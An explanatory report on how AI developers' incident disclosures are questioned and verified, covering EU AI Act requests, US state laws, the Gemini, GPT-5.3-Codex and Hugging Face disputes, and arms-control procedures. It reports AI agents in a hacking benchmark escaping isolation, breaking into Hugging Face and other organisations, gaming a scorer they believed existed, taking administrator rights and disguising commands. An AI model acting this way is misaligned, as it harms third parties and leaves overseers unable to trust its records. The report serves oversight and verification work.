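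The August requests may also have covered the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays more of the Euronews article, adds that the requests concerned two incidents from the summer, and that the AI Office sent them after finding that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient.

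Virkkunen gave Portuguese journalists a different account during a visit to Lisbon on November 9 and 10. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* reports that the earlier requests concerned the companies' general arrangements, and that specific questions about the incidents went out on November 6. In her Dublin speech on October 14, the day of the Euronews report, she also mentioned only security, external evaluation and monitoring.

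Her account is more likely to be right, since she oversees the AI Office and described both rounds of questions herself. The August question about environments that models can't break out of is clearly relevant to the incidents, which may be why Euronews connected the two. "Investigating" is also slightly too strong a word, because The Star describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation.

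### The questions of November 6

By the time of the Lisbon meeting, all the companies had answered the August requests and the AI Office was analysing the replies. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* gives the fullest account of what the Commission still wanted to know from OpenAI and Anthropic: how many incidents had occurred, what kinds had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had corrected their practices.

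*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) gives further details from a report by the news outlet Rapporteur. A Commission spokesperson told Rapporteur that the questions covered changes to the companies' risk assessment and to their security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The companies' other answers depend on monitoring, because a company that can't follow what its models do can't count their incidents reliably.

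The two companies had already reported incidents to the Commission, as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said the reports didn't give a complete picture. She had learned of some cases from the press. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages.

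In Lisbon, Virkkunen also said that companies, and not only OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes don't seem to know what their own agents are doing. In most clarification procedures, the party that answers knows the facts and the verifier worries that it may lie. But if Virkkunen is right, a developer could honestly report four incidents when it had six, because nobody at the company had noticed the other two.

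The AI Office could deal with this by asking how the company looked, for example how many test runs it had carried out since January, how many of them left records of network traffic, and how many of those records someone had searched for unauthorised connections. Suppose a company searched a random 10% of 50,000 runs and found four escapes. The best estimate for all the runs would be about 40, and "four" would be correct only as the number found in the search. If the company had instead searched the runs that looked most suspicious, the AI Office could not scale up the result so simply, so it would also need to ask how the company chose the runs.

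Asking "how many incidents?" also requires defining an incident. In the Hugging Face attack, about 700 agents broke into one company's systems. Anthropic's models gained access to three organisations. One developer might count each organisation, another each test run, and a third each agent. Unless the Commission specified a unit, the two replies could be accurate and still impossible to compare.

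The Commission can also fine a provider for an honest mistake if negligence made its answer incomplete, so a provider that never searched its logs might be liable. It would do better to describe the limits of its search in its reply. The possibility of a fine gives the company a reason to search properly before it answers, and that could be the most useful effect of the November questions.

### Does the Act apply to a model that escapes from a test?

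The answers to those questions may be hard to use if the AI Act doesn't cover the summer's break-ins, which happened during tests. The Act's rules for products mostly start when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service, and the Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before that point.

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thinks its drafters never considered agents that escape from tests, and that it would be a stretch to claim such an agent had been "put into service". Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, so how it applies to these models is a complex question of interpretation.

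In the Euronews article, an unnamed Commission official replied to this objection that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act would become enforceable if a model escaped and then affected the EU market. The official cited Hugging Face, because the company operates globally and the attack affected customers in the EU. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

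The Commission has also taken a broader position, telling Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Virkkunen made the same point to Reuters in an interview relayed by Cointelegraph's *La responsabile tecnologica dell’UE afferma che il blocco può gestire i rischi*. On this view, a provider with a badly isolated test environment could be in breach before anything escapes, whereas the official's narrower view would require the Commission to wait for an escape that affects the EU.

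The Act's text partly supports each side. The exclusion for testing is broad, and Scannell's reading of it is the natural one. But Article 55, which sets out the duties for models with systemic risk, covers risks that may stem from a model's development, and it's hard to see how a provider could reduce those only after release. The exclusion also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the model reached another company's servers, but this looks weak, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

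The exclusion covers activity before a model reaches the market, so much may depend on which model escaped. Scannell's argument would be strongest if the model was an internal prototype, but the exclusion would be much harder to invoke if a developer was testing a model it already sold in the EU. The Commission's November question about which models caused the incidents is therefore relevant to its legal authority as well as to safety.

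The Commission said that OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident, which began in a test, so it must believe that at least one duty can apply to such events. That is compatible with the official's statement that "we won't enforce in the testing phase" if the duty arose when the model reached an outside service, but not if the statement exempts everything that starts as a test.

Even if the Commission is right about the law, some of its remedies are poorly suited to the problem. Withdrawing a model from the EU market achieves nothing if the model was never on it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but he told Soares that providers can say they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut down the model and now use another. He would prefer regulators to specify what a provider must do to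 prevent the next incident, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider has solved the safety problem. He also suggests checking whether OpenAI and Anthropic kept their commitments under the EU's Code of Practice, which include reassessing risks after a serious incident.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, resources and technical expertise. He has an interest in finding the Act adequate because he helped negotiate it. His list of powers includes recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market", which leaves the disputed case unresolved.

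A provider could bring the dispute to court by refusing to answer a question about a test and challenging the resulting fine. But it may prefer to answer, because a refusal would draw attention to the incident and a court might adopt the Commission's broader reading. The Commission also has a reason to avoid court, since it could lose. Both sides can therefore leave the dispute unresolved for some time while the AI Office continues to send questions and receive answers.

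### Months of procedure and weeks of lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into an index of model capabilities. A model typically leads that index for about seven weeks before another overtakes it. The gap between the AI Office's two rounds of questions was about one and a half times that long.

| Interval | Length | Number of typical leads |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in the Commission's binding request to Microsoft in 2024 | 10 days | 0.2 |
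| Officials confirm the July incidents to first AI Act requests | 24 days | 0.5 |
| First requests to November questions | 74 days | 1.5 |
| First requests to December 2 | 100 days | 2.0 |
| A case that takes one year | 365 days | 7.4 |

The Commission can set short deadlines, as it did in the Microsoft case. But ZDFheute reports that the whole procedure usually takes months or even years, and that bans were not under discussion in Brussels in October. The Commission did not ask specifically about the summer's incidents until 14 weeks after its officials had confirmed that they knew of them. The Code of Practice gives developers at most 15 days to submit their first report on an incident.

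A long procedure is a particular problem when the questions concern a single model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is dated September 1, eight days after the first requests went out, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra the same month. A provider that described the safeguards on its best model in August might have released a better one before anyone read the answer. If the AI Office spent a year on a case and then restricted the model, customers might already have moved to its successors.

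The comparison matters less for questions about practices. Developers keep their test environments and monitoring for longer than seven weeks, and a weakness in them can affect successive models. Companies also still sell and use models that no longer lead the index. The AI Office could reduce the problem further by asking each provider to say whether its answer also holds for models in training, and to correct the answer if a later release makes it wrong.

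Speed matters most when the same accident could happen again. If the AI Office learns by asking that a developer's test machines can reach the internet, the developer can fix this in days, even if the Commission never makes a formal finding. The delay between July and November mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic continued to develop and test new models while the Commission didn't know what they had changed.

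### Who would check the answers?

Sources differ somewhat on how many staff are available. In June 2026, Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported more than 140 employees in the AI Office, with over 40 in its safety unit. In July, The Next Web reported that the enforcing unit had 36 people. Fortune reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, which Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

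Reading the answers properly takes a lot of work. METR took about seven weeks to review one part of one risk report, even with Anthropic's cooperation. The AI Office has to assess three subjects for each of the most advanced developers, the training data summaries of more than 30 companies, and now the incident reports. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and can bring in experts from the scientific panel, but Christoph notes that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models.

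Political pressure may also affect how the AI Office responds to a bad answer. An EU official told AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States influences enforcement. Outsiders would find this hard to confirm, because a slow investigation looks much the same whether the cause is caution, a lack of staff or fear of American retaliation.

The scientific panel met Virkkunen in October and, according to a Euronews account relayed by Bot Mutiny, warned that leading developers were building ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices, that many incidents might go unreported, and that more capable models tended to drift further from their intended objectives. These warnings gave the Commission reasons to look further, but sending more written questions to the same companies can only partly fill the gap left by unreported incidents.

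In November, the organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and by researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow its requests with the full range of escalating measures, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including those about computing use and evaluation results.

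The first demand is premature if it means that the Commission should impose the later steps regardless of the replies, because a good answer is supposed to end a case. But the letter is right that the threat of those steps has to be credible, and an AI Office that can't test a provider's statements has little basis for deciding whether an answer is good. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, similarly told Soares's readers in September that information requests are a necessary first step but aren't enough to enforce the Act.

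Governments were also considering measures beyond the Act. Ministers meeting in Brussels on December 1 called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, and Hungary had proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models. These evaluators could give the AI Office evidence that doesn't come from the developer's lawyers, provided that the Commission, not the developer, set the terms of their access.

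Evaluation results are the easier of the open letter's two kinds of declaration to start with. The AI Office can already demand what it needs to check them, namely the model under Article 92 and the original transcripts under Article 91. To check declarations of computing use, it can demand the provider's own records, but Articles 91 to 93 do not explicitly allow it to have electricity meters or other independent equipment installed.

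## How have disputes over developers' disclosures gone outside the EU procedure?

No American law lets an agency question a developer, then evaluate its model, then restrict the model, as the AI Act does. Three US states have passed laws on frontier developers, and federal bodies have older powers to question companies of any kind. Most of the disputes in 2025 and 2026 started with a journalist, a campaign group or the developer's own announcement, and the developer usually decided how much of its answer anyone could check.

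### What American law lets anyone ask

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to report serious events without being asked. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), the report must include the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

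A duty to report works only if the developer notices the incident and decides that it qualifies. If the developer doesn't report an incident, the state has to learn about it from someone else, which is the main use of the public channel and the law's whistleblower protections.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It shortens the deadline to 72 hours and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write its own rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315, enacted in 2026, has the same deadline and maximum fines. It also requires large developers to send the state's emergency management agency a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use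 of models, normally every three months, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026).

Illinois is the only state that requires audits. From January 1, 2028, a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it complied with the law, including whether it followed its own safety framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law also sets requirements for the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the audit, and keep the full version for as long as it deploys the model plus five years, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The law firm Akerman points out that California and New York also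 require safety frameworks but don't yet have a clear mechanism for verifying that developers follow them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, can order a company to answer specific questions in writing by a date it sets, under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act. If the company misses the date, the FTC sends a notice of default, and a penalty of several hundred dollars a day starts 30 days later. That is a small sum for a large developer, which has more to fear from a court order. Members of Congress can also send a company any questions with any deadline, but the company isn't legally required to answer unless a committee issues a subpoena.

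| Route | Who may ask | When an answer is due | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | The developer must report unasked; the Attorney General enforces | 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | The developer must report unasked; the new office and the Attorney General enforce | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
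| SB 315 (Illinois) | The developer must report unasked; only the Attorney General enforces; from 2028 an auditor also asks | 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency; audits once a year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| FTC order | The FTC | The date in the order | Daily penalty; court order |
| Congressional letter | Any member | The date in the letter, if any | Bad publicity; perhaps a subpoena |
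| Congressional subpoena | A committee | The date in the subpoena | Contempt proceedings |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Nobody has a legal right to an answer | No legal deadline | No legal penalty |

None of these routes provides a full escalation process. A committee can follow a letter with a subpoena and then contempt proceedings, and the FTC can go to court to enforce an order, but these steps only increase the pressure to reply. They don't provide for testing the model if the reply looks wrong. The New York office might use its rulemaking power to create a procedure for such tests.

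Much of what developers report under the state laws also stays secret. California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports and risk assessments from the state's public records law, and New York does the same, according to the insurance publisher IRMI. The New York office will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2028. There are good reasons for the secrecy, since a report might describe a security hole that the developer hasn't fixed yet. But outsiders who suspect that a developer failed to report an incident usually can't find out whether it did.

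### Google's missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the company's term for a system card. Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul the year before. These included promises to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks and to explain whether governments or other outsiders took part in testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported the missing card on April 9 in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*.

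Google said the release was only "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, Gemini's head of product, told TechCrunch on April 3 that Google had already run safety tests and would publish a card at the full launch. By then, according to TIME, the company had given the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google published a short card 22 days after the release. On April 28 it added a 17-page version, which described specific tests and mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

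Four months later, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), signed by 63 British parliamentarians, accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. PauseAI is a campaign group whose volunteers had emailed their representatives to collect signatures. The letter demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its future safety reports, and state for each model which government agencies and other outsiders had tested it, and when. It ended by saying that the signatories awaited a response, but it set no deadline.

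Google answered through the press on the day the letter came out. A spokesperson said that the company was keeping its commitments and that its models undergo safety checks "as part of our development process", including by the UK AI Security Institute. Most readers would take this to mean that the institute tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before the public could use it. When TIME asked about this, Google said that it had given the institute the model only after March 25. It also named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis as other testers.

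The exchange with TIME shows how useful a follow-up question can be. The first statement was probably true, but it left out the date, which mattered because Google had promised to test its models before deploying them. Google still had a defence, since the commitment called for independent evaluators only "as appropriate". It could also argue that an experimental release wasn't a deployment, but that argument is weak for a model open to hundreds of millions of people.

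The answer remained unchecked. TIME attributed the date of the institute's access to Google, and the signatories had no power to make Google or the institute produce the records. Google's statement that day did not address the other two demands, for a definition of deployment and a timetable. The letter set no deadline, so there was no date after which Google's silence would count as a refusal.

The campaigners might have learned more by sending the same questions to several companies. Comparable answers from three or four developers would have shown whether Google's delay was unusual and made it harder for any one of them to stay silent. xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it released that July, and OpenAI had taken 22 days to publish one for its Deep Research tool. PauseAI UK's director told TIME that the group had focused on Google because DeepMind's headquarters are in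 London.

### Did GPT-5.3-Codex break SB 53?

About five weeks after California's SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The law makes a large developer's safety framework legally binding. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it treated as reaching the "High" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. At that level, the framework calls for special safeguards against a model that deceives its users, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said that OpenAI appeared not to have put these safeguards in place.

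OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company said that the model lacked such autonomy, citing indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

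The Midas Project questioned whether indirect tests could rule it out, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already had the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law only requires a developer to follow a plan it writes itself and can change when necessary, and to be honest about it.

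To settle the dispute, a court would first have to decide what the framework required. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case then depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. A verifier could start with the introduction to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), which advertises the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". This doesn't contradict OpenAI's reply, since a person can steer the model during such tasks, but it leaves open how long the model can work well without steering.

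The most useful records would date from before the release on February 5. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if the Safety Advisory Group's notes from the previous autumn already listed autonomy as a separate condition. It would look like an excuse if the condition first appeared in a draft of the system card a few days before launch. A regulator could also ask which indirect tests the company used, what score would have counted as long-range autonomy, and whether OpenAI chose that score before seeing the results.

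The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public doesn't know whether anyone questioned OpenAI. This stage of the dispute therefore ended with OpenAI's unchecked public answer, which gave other developers no guidance on how to read their own frameworks. Confidentiality protects a company from the stigma of an unproven accusation, but an agency could still publish its reading of the law without naming anyone.

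### The break-in at Hugging Face

Outsiders examined a developer's records after the most serious incident of 2026. In July, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13. OpenAI learned about the attack from Hugging Face, which announced the intrusion on July 16. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. An internal alarm at OpenAI went off on July 19. OpenAI found evidence on July 20 that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on July 21.

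The first official demand came on August 3, when fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a letter published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). They asked the company to preserve eleven categories of records, protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it could do so safely. They warned that OpenAI could face court sanctions if it failed to preserve the records and a lawsuit followed, but they asked no questions and set no deadline for a reply.

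That was a sensible first move, because a verifier that secures the records early can ask better questions later. The attorneys general relied on consumer protection and privacy law, and their states didn't include California, New York or Illinois. They also got an important fact wrong when they wrote, following press reports, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test.

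The correction came on August 26, when an outside investigation by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents already had the answers. ExploitGym asks an agent to break into a program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks couldn't be solved this way because the flaw the agent was supposed to exploit didn't allow a break-in. The agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours of setting up a shared message board they had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags.

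The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent most of their effort trying to fool this scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack.

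How to prevent this depends on the motive. A company worried about stolen answers would hide them better, but agents that spend days trying to falsify the record of their own behaviour are a more serious problem, because developers and verifiers both rely on that record.

OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it, and their task didn't include checking its claims.

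| Subject | OpenAI's report | The outside investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From the first signs in May to the days after the attack | Almost entirely July 7 to 13 |
| Agents' motive | Cheating on tasks that seemed impossible | Learning how to fool the scorer, since they could already produce the flags |
| Why nobody at OpenAI noticed | Monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test | Out of scope |
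| Other organisations affected | The agents also accessed other third parties | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's own investigation and fixes | Describes them | Out of scope |
| Evidence for the reader | Text and a technical timeline | Agents' messages and excerpts from their reasoning |

In its report, OpenAI admitted that it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and that the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. These admissions are fairly credible because they hurt the company. But they don't establish that the list is complete, and the outside investigators couldn't check whether it was. OpenAI said it had also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but that statement doesn't specify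 which findings CrowdStrike tested, or how.

Forlini noticed that OpenAI's report doesn't give the instructions that the agents received. The instructions matter because a developer can adapt ExploitGym's standard prompts, and the wording might have encouraged the agents to persist. The outside investigators had agreed with OpenAI to look into this as one of seven questions.

### What access did the investigators have?

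Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, instead of the two originally planned. Fortune (2026) reports that commentators asked why OpenAI had given them so little time and limited them to one part of the incident.

On the first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that its staff had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. This selection method shows what the attackers did but can miss agents that used the board for something else. The investigators wrote a first report and raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. The company invited them back on August 5 to clarify this. In their second report, the investigators noted that the data were still incomplete, and on August 15 OpenAI let them return to examine 1,196 transcripts, chosen with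 a simple search for any agent that had used the main board.

This was an informal clarification procedure. The investigators described what was missing, the developer supplied it, and the new data changed the investigators' conclusions. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project. On the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent that had coordinated hundreds of others.

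They also tested completeness themselves. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find, for each one, the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From this they concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The method is worth copying because it compares two sets of records. If OpenAI had withheld the transcripts of a fifth of the agents' messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no match. (A company that doctored both sets consistently could still defeat it.)

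Other limits were harder to overcome. According to The Decoder's summary, METR had said in July that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behaviour. The investigators spoke to nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, but the agreed scope excluded the origins of the behaviour in training. They also couldn't run the internal prototype that led the attack. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Disabling a dangerous model is reasonable, but it prevents anyone from testing whether the model would do the same again.

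The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. The copies produced more than a thousand pages and made errors that took a while to catch. The investigators checked excerpts by hand but acknowledged that they had still deferred substantially to the AI.

A more unusual problem was that the agents under investigation had had access to the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had successfully disguised one command as another. All the cases the investigators found were small trials and easy to spot, and they saw no agent succeed in deleting messages. But by July 19 the agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on July 20. The investigators thought it unlikely that the agents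 had altered the board significantly, but couldn't rule it out. After an incident like this one, a verifier has to consider whether the company's AI has edited the logs, in addition to the usual worry that the company has. Developers should therefore keep a copy of their logs where their agents can't reach it.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside report except a general description of its terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, and the investigators paraphrased others. They said the report disclosed any other redaction important to their conclusions. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI. The investigators admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions.

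Competent outsiders checked the public account of the agents' behaviour between July 7 and 13 against detailed records, and that account corrected a widespread mistake. The public has mainly OpenAI's word about its safeguards, the extent of the damage and the company's repairs. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve records on many of these subjects, including earlier intrusions, staff complaints and the safety procedures for tests. Those records could still be checked if a state went to court.

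It is unclear whether California received a report. The Future of Privacy Forum's summary counts a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards as a critical safety incident, and the agents plainly did that. But the law as enacted is narrower, and requires among other things that the model's deception show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether it did. If the law applied, the report was due by August 4, 15 days after OpenAI found the evidence, and it would be confidential.

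### A fourth incident and a late report

Anthropic's disclosures give more reason to ask whether a developer has disclosed everything. In July 2026 the company said that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. In September it disclosed a fourth incident.

If the fourth incident happened after the July statement, that statement may have been complete at the time. If it happened before, the statement was incomplete, perhaps because Anthropic hadn't found the incident yet. A verifier would therefore ask when each incident happened and when the company discovered it. The answer to the European Commission's November question about the number of incidents will be much more useful if it includes both dates.

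The verifier could also estimate how many incidents remain undiscovered by having two teams search the same logs independently. Suppose that the first team finds four incidents and the second finds three, two of which the first had also found. The second team's results suggest that the first team finds about two incidents in three, so the total is probably about

4 × 3 / 2 = 6.

The two teams have found five incidents between them, which leaves about one that neither has found. With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. It will also be too low if both teams miss the same kinds of incident, for instance because they rely on the same alarm. Even so, it is more useful to the verifier than a developer's assurance that it has looked carefully.

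OpenAI's next case concerned the timing of a report. The company learned in August that its AI had accessed a portal of Medicare, a public health insurance scheme, and reported this on September 10. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August it found out. The report would have missed New York's 72-hour limit, had that limit been in force and applied to the event. It would have met California's 15-day limit only if OpenAI had learned of the access on August 26 or later.

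After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI went public within a day of finding the evidence. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI had little to gain by waiting. A company that discovers an incident first has more freedom to decide when to report it, so a regulator should ask for evidence of the discovery date, such as the first internal alert or message.

### The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission

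Two federal inquiries could legally require AI developers to answer questions. In September 2026, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. On September 30, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

The two inquiries have different strengths. A senator can publish a company's answers, or its failure to answer, and can question executives in public. The FTC can demand documents from several companies and compare them, but normally keeps an investigation confidential until it brings a case or closes the matter. It enforces consumer protection and competition law, so its strongest questions are about whether a company deceived its customers. For example, it could ask whether a developer advertised its models as safe after its own staff had reported escapes from tests. The FTC would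 find it harder to penalise a developer for weak safeguards that the developer had never described to anyone.

### Which answers did anyone check?

The three best-documented disputes ended differently, and the party asking the questions never set a public deadline for the answer.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google kept its Seoul commitments | OpenAI followed its safety framework | OpenAI's account of what its agents did and why |
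| Who questioned it | Journalists and 63 parliamentarians | The Midas Project | METR and Redwood; fifteen attorneys general separately demanded that OpenAI keep its records |
| Deadline | None | None | None; OpenAI and the investigators agreed on visits |
| Answer | Three testers named; government access only after release | The safeguards weren't required, because the model lacked long-range autonomy | Transcripts, messages and conversations with staff |
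| Outcome | Unchecked; the demands for a definition and a timetable lapsed | Unchecked | Checked for the agents' behaviour; unchecked for safeguards, damage and repairs |

Anthropic's count of its incidents and OpenAI's account of the Medicare access are also unchecked, because the public has only the companies' own statements.

OpenAI had more reason to cooperate after the attack on Hugging Face than Google had in 2025. Hugging Face had published its own evidence, so OpenAI couldn't simply deny the incident or describe it as it pleased. Critics of Google and of the Midas Project's target had only public documents. Hugging Face's logs gave outsiders a source that OpenAI didn't control, and a developer has a strong reason to answer accurately when it expects others to check its answer against such a source.

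## How have clarification procedures fared in disputes between states?

For decades, states have asked each other formal questions about weapons under rules that set deadlines and next steps. In the best-known disputes, the answers rarely satisfied whoever had asked. Some of the questions were still useful, for example because they proved a declaration false or left a list of open issues that inspectors could use years later.

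### Deadlines and next steps

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the IAEA runs nuclear safeguards. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would ban every nuclear explosion, and the Mine Ban Convention forbids anti-personnel mines. The Vienna Document commits the states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) to inform each other about military activities.

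| Rules | Who may ask | Deadline for the reply | Next step | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | Any member state, directly or through the Executive Council | 10 days | Further questions, perhaps with an expert group; special sessions; a challenge inspection at any time | Yes, since 1997 |
| Nuclear test ban, Article IV | Any member state, directly or through the Executive Council | 48 hours | Further questions; special meeting of the Council; on-site inspection if 30 of its 51 members agree | No; all 44 states on a list must ratify first |
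| Mine Ban Convention, Article 8 | Any member state, through the UN Secretary-General | 28 days | Meeting of the member states; fact-finding mission by majority vote | Yes, since 1999 |
| Nuclear safeguards with the Additional Protocol | The IAEA | None fixed | Access to the place in question, usually at 24 hours' notice; special inspection; report to the UN Security Council | Yes, for the states that have accepted them |
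| Vienna Document, chapter III | Any participating state | 48 hours | Meeting of the two states within 48 hours; meeting of all participating states | A political commitment, never a treaty |

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* sets out the most detailed of these procedures. A state that receives a question must send enough information to answer it and explain how that information resolves the matter. If the question goes through the Executive Council, a committee of member states, the state that asked should receive the reply within 12 days. If it finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again. The Council may then have a group of experts examine the evidence, but the article sets no deadline for their report. If the doubt remains after 60 days, the state that asked can request a special session of all member states.

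The test ban's procedure is much faster because some traces of an explosion soon fade. Even a question sent through the Council should get a reply within 96 hours. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) describes three years of disagreement over whether a state should have to ask for clarification before it could demand an inspection. Some negotiators wanted this requirement, and others feared that a guilty state would use the questions to gain time. Under the compromise, states should first make "every effort" to clarify a concern "whenever possible", and a state that demands an inspection without asking has to explain why. Officials began drafting guidelines and template letters for the procedure in 2002 but shelved them a year later.

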